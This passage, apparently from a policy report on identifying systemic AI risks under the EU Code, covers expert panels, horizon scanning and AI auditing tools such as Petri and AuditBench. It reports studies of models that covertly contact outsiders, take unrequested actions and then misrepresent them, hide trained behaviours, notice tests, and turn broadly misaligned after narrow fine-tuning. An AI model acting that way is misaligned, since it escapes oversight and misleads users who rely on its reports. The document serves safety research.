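A broad list takes more work than a narrow one, and a team that has to consider 2,000 candidates may give none of them much thought. Tse and colleagues deliberately chose a short list and explained what they left out, which makes their choice easier to defend. But for a search that is supposed to be open-ended, it seems better to start with a broad list and spend very little time on each entry. Rejecting a weak candidate takes a minute and leaves a record that a later reviewer can question. No such record exists for a risk that never reached the list.

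Whether companies should share their lists is harder to decide. Under the European Commission's text, cooperation may involve agreements to share information relevant to risk assessment, with protection for sensitive material. Sharing is cheaper and lets companies learn from each other's discoveries. Some risks are also invisible to any single company. In the electricity example, suppose ten of the twenty power companies used a rival developer's model that behaved the same way. Each developer would calculate that its own customers were withholding 2.5 gigawatts, leaving 3.5 spare, and would conclude that the grid could easily survive the loss of a reactor.

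The main argument against sharing lists is that people who start from the same list tend to look in the same places. Companies may also be reluctant to circulate a document full of unproven dangers with their name on it, and some entries would give an attacker ideas. A reasonable compromise is for each company to draft its list alone and exchange it afterwards, without the operational details of any attack. Comparing the drafts would then show which risks some companies missed or decided to leave out.

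## Asking experts and scanning for early signs

Combining entries from published lists uses only what somebody has already written down. Pharmacists, bank supervisors and fraud investigators know of dangers they have never documented, so a developer has to ask them. Frontier companies do consult people, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that their safety frameworks mention only unstructured processes, such as workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, and don't describe a systematic method.

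### Private lists, Delphi and IDEA

The simplest method is to have people write before they talk. Suppose a developer asks ten people what could go wrong with its chatbot. One is a pharmacist whose customers have started to change their doses on a chatbot's advice. If the meeting opens with the head of security talking about hackers, the pharmacist may decide her point is off topic. If everyone spends twenty minutes writing a list alone, and a facilitator reads the lists aloud without names, the group will hear about the doses.

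A Delphi study is a series of anonymous questionnaires. In the first round, each expert answers and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can change their answers. Nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public, and someone who misread a question can correct the mistake.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts a group discussion between two rounds of private scoring. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for ethical problems in the use of AI to enhance soldiers' performance. Participants investigated and submitted issues, scored them anonymously, discussed the highest-scoring ones at a workshop and scored them again in private. During the discussion they tried to agree only on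 the meaning of technical terms, because pressure to agree can distort individual judgement. The organisers also assigned each issue at least two "cynics", who had not proposed it, to research it in depth.

### HAZOP and STPA

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers question a group about a particular system. The group takes each feature and asks what would cause more of it, less of it or none, and what would follow. One feature of a companion chatbot might be the time a person spends with it, which the designers expected to be half an hour a day. For "more", the group might consider a user who talks to the chatbot for six hours a night and stops seeing friends. For "none", the group might consider the company withdrawing the model without warning from people who relied on it every evening. A group that asked only what the chatbot might do wrong would probably miss the harm from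 withdrawal.

A HAZOP needs an intended value to deviate from, so it suits a finished product better than a general-purpose model. The structured what-if technique is easier to apply to a model with no fixed use because its prompts are looser.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable. Analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what, which can include people, software and AI agents. For each command a controller can give, they ask whether a hazard could arise if the controller:

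- does not give it;
- gives it;
- gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- keeps it up for the wrong length of time.

Finally, they work out what could lead to each of these mistakes.

Suppose the banks' payments all run on software built on one model, and an operator at each bank can switch to a backup service. If the operator does not switch during a fault, payments stop. If the operator switches when nothing is wrong, the slower backup may delay people's wages. An operator might also switch too late because the screen shows payments sent instead of payments received. The diagram would show that every bank uses the same backup provider, so if twelve operators switch within ten minutes, the backup could collapse too, even though each operator was right to switch.

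Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to capability thresholds and model evaluations, because hazards can come from interactions between safeguards, people and software that each look safe alone. But STPA starts from a list of losses, so it is better at finding new routes to a familiar harm than at finding harms nobody thought to include.

### Evidence for estimating and for discovering

Most of the evidence for expert panels concerns estimates. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* notes that Delphi began as a forecasting technique. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, so researchers can check whether people's second answers were more accurate than their first. Tests of this kind on IDEA, using political events and ecological quantities, found that discussion generally improved the groups' estimates. Researchers have no comparable set of correct answers for checking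 how well a panel identifies unlisted risks.

The evidence on generating ideas comes mainly from psychology. Since the 1950s, experiments have repeatedly found that people who write down ideas alone and then pool their lists produce more ideas than the same number of people brainstorming aloud, partly because only one person can talk at a time. This supports asking experts to list risks privately before they discuss them. However, the experiments mostly counted ideas on everyday questions, and a longer list of possible risks is useful only if some of them are real.

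The evidence for HAZOP and STPA comes mostly from experience in industry. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but Google made this judgement in hindsight, about services it had built itself. Mylius also worked through one AI scenario and concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, though one scenario is too few to tell how often that happens.

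A developer can reasonably use private writing to lengthen its list of risks, HAZOP or STPA to find routes to harm in a particular product, and Delphi or IDEA to decide which candidate risks to investigate first. A low score in a Delphi study is a poor reason to delete a candidate.

### How a horizon scan works

A workshop collects what people know on one day. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of change, and it works best if the same group repeats it. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of research on invasive species, distinguishes horizon scanning from surveys that ask stakeholders to name hot topics, since these surveys only catalogue and frame ideas that people already have.

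*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, reports the seventeenth annual scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife. The 26 panellists canvassed colleagues and social media, consulting about 700 people in total, and each submitted two to five issues. The organisers removed six of the 96 submissions as out of scope and merged duplicates, which left 88.

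Every panellist then privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its likely impact over the next five to ten years. The organisers randomly gave each panellist one of three differently ordered lists, so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same issues. They marked an issue as too well known if more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of it. Any panellist could argue for keeping a marked or low-ranked issue, and the panel kept one this way.

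Each panellist researched four or five of the remaining 35 issues, all submitted by someone else, and the panel discussed all 35 at a workshop in September 2025. The panellists then scored each issue again, and the 15 with the highest median ranks became the published list.

One of the 15 is the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones trail, typically for 5 to 20 kilometres, and usually leave on the ground. The war in Ukraine has made these drones common, and the cable can kill birds, wild mammals and livestock. A list of threats compiled from earlier conservation research would not have included it. This idea and four others among the final 15 came from people outside the 26-member panel, so the panel would have missed a third of its published findings if it had consulted nobody.

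Each year the panel also reviews issues it chose ten years earlier. The 2016 list included artificial superintelligence, which developed quickly, and unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which an international agreement has since prevented. The review covers only issues the panel selected, so it doesn't show what the panel missed. Sutherland and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether appearing in a scan changed how an issue developed.

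AI developers should not copy the rule on novelty. Morrison, Alix and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, used a similar method with 18 experts, who reduced 97 submissions to ten. They removed three issues that had ranked near the top, including land-use intensification, because researchers already knew them well. That makes sense for a journal article, but a developer's most common failure is probably to omit a harm that specialists know well, such as Legionnaires' disease in the case of the hot-water tank. The panel should therefore count a risk as new if it is missing from the company's own list.

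### Following up weak signals

Morrison et al. looked for issues by talking to colleagues and by reading social media, news, podcasts, official reports and recent research. A developer can use the same sources and give high priority to users' own accounts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) argues that taxonomies built from academic papers, expert opinion and media reports may not capture harms in time, or in the words that affected people use. For example, a pharmacist's customer would not call her problem "overreliance".

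Software can read far more than people can, but *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out that automated searches depend on well-chosen keywords, and a new problem may not have any yet. Experts also know things that are not online. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) warns that AI tools can fabricate material, so people have to check what they produce. In the conservation scan, two submitted issues turned out to be AI-generated. The panel examined them more strictly, and neither reached the final 15. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) explores using groups of AI agents to suggest risks and help people think of more.

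A signal is of little use unless someone follows it up. Suppose an employee who reads pharmacists' forums finds three posts about customers who changed a dose on a chatbot's advice. Three posts are weak evidence, so the company could make one person responsible for searching its logs for similar conversations and asking two pharmacy chains to count cases for a month. The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to the results. For example, fewer than five cases might lead to another check in three months, and more than fifty to a full analysis.

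Annual scanning suits conservation, where most threats develop over years. AI changes faster, so developers need to watch for signals continuously, run a short scan before each major release and perhaps do one full scan a year.

### What recent AI panels found

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each subdomain in which they had relevant knowledge.

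The surveyed experts' average estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks, if governments and companies take no further measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

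The study ranked listed risks and did not look for others. Its fixed format worked poorly for one unusual item, harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for such harm, and the experts found the question hard to interpret. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean the risk is unimportant.

The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use may deserve a closer look. It ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose their three main concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people. An open question in the first round about which serious risks were missing from the list would have taken little effort and let the study look for unlisted risks too.

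Hereth and colleagues did ask for new issues. Their 33 participants produced 62, which they reduced to 12. These include the hacking of brain implants connected to AI, and the moral harm of taking an enhancement away from someone. The issues are much more specific than entries on general AI lists, partly because the organisers asked participants to avoid broad topics. But the workshop took place in June 2022 and the results appeared in December 2025, when most of the five years had passed for the issues that the panel expected to matter within that time.

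The conservation panel also found harms from AI that a group of AI specialists would be unlikely to think of. Small sensors that analyse bird calls on the spot may not have room to store the recordings, so later scientists could not check the results. Detailed simulations of an environment could lead people to neglect field observations. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) recommends a related approach for AI agents at work, starting from specific job tasks and looking for risks not yet in incident records.

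### How a panel loses a finding

Panel members often share a background, partly because organisers commonly ask participants to recommend colleagues, who tend to have read the same papers and attended the same conferences. Both AI studies did this, though Saeri and colleagues also used an open application form. Even so, 79 per cent of their experts were from Europe or North America. In the scan by Hereth and colleagues, 26 of the 33 participants came from the humanities and social sciences. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* had 38 participants from 13 countries, while an earlier scan in 2017 had 27 from only Britain and the United States.

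Private submissions and anonymous scores reduce the influence of dominant participants. Anonymity matters most inside a company, where a junior engineer may not want to dispute the head of safety's favourite scenario.

Broadly worded issues can also displace specific ones. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, the report of the 2017 scan, explains that a broad issue typically scores higher than a narrow one because it includes many narrow ones. "Loss of control" would therefore score higher than "agents from twenty power companies hold back electricity on the same evening", although the second is much more useful to a developer deciding what to investigate.

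Averaging scores can eliminate a correct minority view even when nobody demands agreement. Suppose 23 of 24 panellists give an issue 100 points out of 1,000, and the only one who has worked in a hospital pharmacy gives it 950. The issue averages about 135 and ranks below one that everyone gives 400. Medians can have the same effect. If 12 members of a 26-person panel ranked an issue first and the other 14 ranked it last, its median rank would be last. When the purpose is to find what others have overlooked, a single strong dissent from someone with relevant experience may be the most valuable result.

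Secrecy is harder to overcome, because outside experts cannot think about abilities they have never heard of, and companies do not like to describe unreleased models. One solution is to give the experts a short description of a hypothetical model, such as an agent that can run a small firm's accounts for a month without supervision. They can then consider what might happen without learning whether the model exists. But the staff who write the description may leave out odd behavior that seemed unimportant, so the panel should also include some of the people who use the model every day.

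### A protocol with numbers

Published scans have involved 14 to 38 participants, and a panel of 24 would be a sensible size for a frontier developer. Twelve members should come from outside AI, in fields such as medicine, banking supervision, electricity, schools and fraud investigation. Six could be independent AI researchers and six could be company staff. The company should recruit the outsiders through professional bodies and an open call, and replace about a third of the panel each year.

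| Stage | What happens | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Each member consults ten people and privately submits three specific issues, 72 in all | Original wording and source |
| Merging | Two facilitators, who do not score, combine duplicates, leaving perhaps 60 | Which issues they merged, and why |
| First scoring | Members privately score how bad each harm would be and how poorly the company's list covers it | Every score, under a code number |
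| Shortlist | The top 20 go forward, and each member may rescue one more | A written reason for each rescue |
| Review | Two members who did not propose the issue study it, one building the most plausible route to harm and one acting as cynic | Evidence on both sides |
| Workshop | Members discuss the issues for two days, then score them privately again | Both sets of scores and any minority statement |
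| Follow-up | One named person watches each issue that remains open | Next check date and result |

The panel does not score probability, which is left to the later analysis. Members would probably use the right of rescue sparingly, since the conservation panel rescued one issue and the pollinator panel none. If six members used it, the workshop would have 26 issues. Discussing each for 25 minutes would take about 11 hours, and the 52 reviews would come to just over two per person.

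Two rounds of scoring are enough when agreement is not the goal, and more experts drop out with each extra round. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, about a fifth dropped out over three rounds. If each member spends five days on the exercise, a full scan takes 120 working days, which a company that trains frontier models can manage.

The results belong in the company's risk register. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register include the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and a history of changes. If the company consulted a panel, the register should also list the members' fields. A later reader who sees that nobody knew about energy markets will then understand why the blackout is missing.

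### A foresight unit in the AI Office

A company's panel can draw on knowledge of the company's own unreleased models, but not those of other companies. The AI Office will receive confidential reports from every signatory, so it could notice patterns that no single company can see. Suppose three developers each mention that an agent left notes for itself in a hidden file, and each treats this as a minor fault. Someone who read all three reports might suspect a common cause.

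The foresight unit that the Code's chairs proposed in July 2025 would be well suited to this work. Signatories must consider what the Office sends them, so they would all have to take a warning from the unit into account when they next search for risks. But there are only about 5 to 15 providers, so even a vague warning could reveal whose model had prompted it. To avoid this, the unit might have to wait until two companies had reported the same behaviour, or describe the risk without mentioning any evidence.

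In their statement on the text the European Commission published, the chairs also backed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wanted the Commission to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading specialists directly, paying them well above normal government salaries and hiring them quickly.

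The technical specialists the chairs had in mind could interpret the reports, but in a unit of only such people, the members would share a background, as they do on many expert panels. The unit could borrow colleagues from the Commission's health, energy and financial services departments for each scan. It would also need protection from the Office's urgent deadlines.

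## Testing a model without a fixed hazard in mind

Expert panels can predict what a model might do, but some behaviour appears only when people use the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), from which SaferAI's rating criteria derive, therefore includes open-ended red teaming in risk identification. A developer first reviews the risks in the literature and may exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Internal and external testers then explore the model without set categories, looking for risk factors that the review missed.

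Their example of such a factor is long context, the ability to take in a great deal of text at once. Assessors had assumed that models would make biological weapons easier to build through what they learned in training. Once a model could read many documents during a conversation, it could also help by using the knowledge in them. The harm was already on the usual lists, but the assumption behind the assessment no longer held.

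Findings then go into risk models, which are step-by-step scenarios of how a harm could occur. Suppose a pharmacist testing a chatbot complains of tiredness, and the chatbot suggests halving her blood pressure tablets. Staff first check whether this happens again with different wording. If it does, they sketch the possible causes. Campos and colleagues suggest using a fishbone diagram for this. If the problem still looks serious, staff write out the scenario (a patient complains, the chatbot suggests a lower dose, the patient doesn't call a doctor, the patient has a stroke) and estimate how likely each step is.

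Campos and colleagues want developers to do most risk management before the final training run, partly to avoid commercial pressure as a release approaches. Open-ended red teaming is one of the few tasks they leave until later, because it needs the actual model. This timing makes it one of the easiest tasks to cut short when a release is late.

### The brief, the access and the finding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies the usual safety tests in its *Issue Brief*. Benchmarks score a model against standard criteria so that others can repeat the test and compare results. Red teaming is usually more adversarial and often simulates a particular attacker, but the Forum says it also works well for exploring novel risks. The table shows how the three approaches might differ for a general-purpose chatbot.

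| | Benchmark | Targeted red team | Open-ended testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Put these 500 questions to the model | Find out whether the model helps fraudsters | Use the model as your own clients would, and report anything that surprises you |
| Access | An ordinary connection | Versions with and without safeguards | The same versions, plus the tools that customers will connect |
| Time | Hours | Until the question has an answer | A fixed budget, because the search has no natural end |
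| Expertise | Staff who can run the software | Specialists in fraud | People from many fields, including some who know little about AI |
| Finding | A score | Evidence for or against the suspected danger | Any behaviour that nobody predicted, with a record that lets others repeat it |

A team that may use any method to show that a model helps hackers is still a targeted team, because the hazard it tests for is fixed. As discussed earlier, Measure 3.2 of the EU Code leaves open whether a signatory must ever test without a fixed hazard in mind.

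Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Anthropic notes that test questions can leak into the training data of later models, and that models can improve until a test no longer measures anything of interest. Open-ended testing has no fixed questions to leak, but two testers will rarely produce comparable results.

Campos and colleagues ask for a red team with enough expertise, time, resources and access, and for a promise from the developer not to interfere with or suppress outside testers' findings. This promise matters more for open-ended testing than for a benchmark, because outsiders will notice if a company leaves a well-known score out of its report, but they cannot tell that a finding is missing if they had no reason to expect it.

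### People exploring by hand

Campos and colleagues recommend OpenAI's 2024 model card for GPT-4o as a foundation for a systematic method. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to the model at several stages of development. During testing, the voice version occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A list of risks written in advance might well have included voice cloning, but as something a fraudster would request.

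People are good at noticing that something is strange before they can say what it is. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the manner of an updated GPT-4o felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for flattery, and its standard tests and trials with small groups of users looked good, so it released the update. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

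In this case the exploratory testers gave a better warning than the scores, but the company had no rule for acting on an impression. Such a rule could be simple. For example, if two testers independently say that a model seems different, a staff member could spend three days comparing its answers with the previous version's before anyone approves the release.

The main weakness of human testing is its low volume. If 20 testers each hold four conversations an hour for 40 hours, they produce 3,200 conversations. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance that any of them sees it is about 27 per cent. Raising the chance to about 95 per cent would take 30,000 conversations, or about 190 testers working for a week, and companies are unlikely to hire that many before every release.

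### AI agents as auditors

Developers have therefore started to use AI models as testers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for this. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a few sentences describing a situation to explore. One model, the auditor, plays the user, simulates whatever documents and software the situation needs, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. It can also go back and try another approach. A second model, the judge, then scores the transcripts, and researchers read the most interesting ones.

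The first release came with 111 seed instructions and 36 scoring dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation. Anthropic ran it on 14 models. Recreating an earlier test, which had taken more than an afternoon to build, took about 15 minutes.

While running these varied seeds, the researchers repeatedly saw models try to tell outsiders about perceived wrongdoing by the simulated organisation. Anthropic had seen this behaviour in earlier audits and now tested for it deliberately. Researchers gave each model a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and placed evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Models were more likely to contact outsiders when acting on their own than when reporting to a user, and when the organisation's leaders were involved.

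Some models occasionally tried to report acts that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly responding to a story pattern in which secretive emails usually mean a crime. An agent that reads a company's mail could therefore leak confidential papers because of a misunderstanding. The test settings gave the models unusual freedom, so these results do not show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

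Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users. When researchers read the transcripts behind the score, they found that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when asked. The judge scored unrequested initiative and deception separately, so neither score alone would have shown the combination. This matters because users who ask an agent what it has done rely on the answer to find mistakes.

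Petri is not fully open-ended, because each seed instruction states a hypothesis. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that people still had to supply good hypotheses because models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though newer models may be better at it. The 2026 version added 70 seeds, covering situations such as collusion between agents. Anthropic advises researchers to brainstorm widely, including about behaviours that only future models might show. A developer could also write seeds from its own starting list and from an expert panel's submissions.

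In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent finds a behaviour without being told which one to look for. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to hide a behaviour.

Each version of the model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and further training made it less likely to admit the behaviour. The agent chatted with a version and then submitted ten guesses about what its behaviour was. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

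The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The agent succeeded in only 30.9 per cent of runs when it could read transcripts from Petri's default seeds. The transcripts helped it recognise models that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone), but it did worse at recognising a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, against 60). Sheshadri and colleagues blame the default seeds, many of which involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. A narrow set of seeds thus limits what testing finds, much as a narrow list of risks does.

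These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the agent knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found it in more than 80 per cent of runs when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which case is closer to behaviour that arises by accident.

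Giving the auditor more information does not reliably help. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that access to a codebase sometimes reduced how much of the target behaviour a Petri auditor drew out, and found no convincing benefit from transcripts of the model's past behaviour. An alternative to searching through prompts is to briefly retrain a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this can bring out hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it thoroughly with other methods.

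Outsiders can run these audits too. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic passed the tool's development to an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). That should make Petri's results more credible when it is used to test Anthropic's own models.

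### Emergent misalignment

The best-documented surprise of this kind came from a research team outside the large developers. In February 2025, the team reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had changed how it responded on unrelated subjects. The journal version is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

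The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. They used 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers expected. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning here harmful or hostile to people. In some answers the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it recommended violence or praised the Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

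Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, as well as their content. Later work found similar effects from other narrow training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 27 to 35 per cent of cases after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports material.

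Researchers dispute how much of this comes from harmful training data. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. Using a similar method to judge the answers, it found that 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned in one test (5.9 per cent) and 47 of 1,039 in another (4.5 per cent). Some earlier experiments with harmful data found similarly low rates. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that harmful data caused the change, but these results do not explain the gap between 20 per cent and zero in GPT-4o.

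The dispute over causes matters less for risk identification than it might seem. If harmless training can also shift a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, there is even more reason to test those areas after every change. A company that fine-tuned a model for programming and tested only its code would have found the security flaws but missed the changes in its other behaviour. Eight questions on other subjects were enough to show that something was wrong. Betley and colleagues caution that such questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice, so a result like theirs should prompt further investigation.

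### What ordinary use reveals

Testers may all miss a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000, but a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day will show it about 100 times daily. It is difficult to find those conversations without having staff read people's private messages.

Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, analyses conversations without a fixed hazard in mind. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title. Analysts see only groups that are large enough to protect individuals. In one case the groups revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked innocent by itself, so checking them one at a time would have given no reason to flag them.

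The privacy rule makes this kind of search less effective. If ten people ask a chatbot about changing the dose of a rare medicine, their group may be too small for anyone to see. A developer could partly compensate by having the software flag small, unusual groups for a few authorised staff, with strict limits on what those staff may open.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) tests a different way of sorting conversations, which picks out those that produce extreme readings along particular directions inside a model. It uses public chat datasets in place of real traffic. In models that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, many of the conversations it picked out concerned Harry Potter. The method did not need the forgotten topic as an input. The paper acknowledges that the method can find only behaviour that occurs in the sample. Every analysis of real use has this limit, so past conversations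 will not reveal harms that depend on a new tool or a new kind of customer.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Most suit known types of problem because the organiser has to define what earns a reward, but the definition can be broad. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for evidence of harm caused by its photo-cropping software, and the winning entry showed that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. An AI developer could pay a small fixed sum for any surprising behaviour that its staff can reproduce, whether or not it seems dangerous, and more if it proves serious.

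User reports cost less and don't require anyone to define a category first, as the flattery episode showed. However, they come from people who recognise a problem. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot has little reason to complain, and an isolated user who has come to depend on one may defend it. Staff also notice problems by accident, which is one reason Campos and colleagues want companies to have anonymous reporting channels and a culture in which people can raise concerns.

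### Graders, test awareness and harms outside the model

People can't read all 30,000 transcripts, so an automated judge selects which ones they see. The judge scores what its instructions describe. Anthropic included a broad "misaligned behaviour" category to catch anything worrying, but warns that the judge may miss subtle cases and flag harmless ones. A single overall score can also hide differences in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and found that models with similar misalignment rates could behave very differently, and that a low rate could conceal large changes in individual behaviours.

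Developers can reduce this problem by changing which transcripts people read. The AuditBench experiment ranked Petri's transcripts by how bizarre they were as well as how concerning.

An unlisted risk may look odd before it looks dangerous, so the first of those scores is arguably more useful. People should also read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts, the only way to learn what the judge overlooks. Using judges from several companies helps too. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models more favorably than other judges did.

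Models may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. With these changes, the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested fell by a median of 47 per cent, though a model may react to a test without commenting on it. Some models also took less unrequested initiative, probably because they missed opportunities that had become less conspicuous.

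Tests run by AI auditors are unrealistic partly because the auditors do not write like people. Anthropic found that its auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users did, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. This should make tests more realistic, but good behaviour in a test will remain weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Developers can check whether test results match real use by comparing them with their analysis of real conversations.

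Tests of a single model cannot reveal some harms. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limited each Petri audit to 30 auditor turns. The dependence on a chatbot described earlier develops over many more messages, each of which may be kind and sensible. To find that harm, a developer would have to follow real users over time, with their consent, and ask about their lives as well as their chats.

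The blackout described earlier is even harder to find by testing. A tester who watched only one of the twenty agents would have nothing to report. Testers could simulate all twenty agents and a power grid, but they would first need a reason to consider electricity, which analysis of real use might give them.

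## Deciding which candidates count as systemic risks

After consulting published lists and expert panels and running open-ended tests, a company may have several hundred candidate risks. In the last step of Measure 2.1, it decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from its model. Appendix 1.2 of the Code guides this decision with three "essential" characteristics (the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain) and six "contributing" ones. One of the six is asymmetric impact, meaning that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

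### Strict conditions or points to weigh

Appendix 1.2 introduces all nine characteristics as "considerations" that "inform" identification. On that wording, a company could weigh them together, and a fast, cascading, irreversible harm might qualify as a systemic risk even if its link to advanced capabilities was doubtful. But three of the characteristics are called "essential", which suggests that a risk must have them, and all three refer to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act.

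The chapter's recital on interpretation favours the stricter reading. In cases of doubt, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the legal definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of harm. A harm that does not meet the definition is not a systemic risk. In the July 2026 version of its answers about the final Code, the European Commission adds that the Code does not extend providers' existing obligations. A company may therefore drop a candidate that clearly lacks one essential characteristic, even if the other six look alarming.

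The contributing characteristics are still useful as evidence. A risk that grows with a model's capabilities is more likely to be specific to them, and a risk that cascades probably has a larger market impact. But a company should not treat these characteristics as requirements. For example, it should not rule out damage to mental health because that damage builds up slowly.

Companies also have to decide whether to judge a candidate with the model's safeguards in place. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not exempt a model from the rules because of its safeguards. The same approach makes sense for individual risks, because a company that drops a candidate on the grounds that a filter blocks the harm has no further duty to check whether the filter works. If it keeps the candidate, it can still take the filter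 into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### How closely a harm must be tied to the frontier

The Act defines high-impact capabilities but does not explain when a risk is "specific" to them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three readings.

The strictest reading of "specific" requires the whole category of harm to be absent from less advanced models. This would exclude cyber offence, which the Code names as a systemic risk, because older models can also help attackers. The loosest reading only requires the harm to come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have it too. Almost any harm would then qualify, which would make the word redundant.

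Under the remaining reading, a harm is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that this reading fits the Act best, partly because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how large a difference counts as significant.

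The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter want a narrow scope. In their statement on the final Code, they ask the Commission to declare that it interprets the obligations "as only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their immediate concern was how many companies the obligations would cover, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's training threshold within a few years. Another, more practical argument for their position is that duties on the newest models will not prevent a harm that an older, freely downloadable model can also cause, and that a rule for all chatbots or all hiring software would work better.

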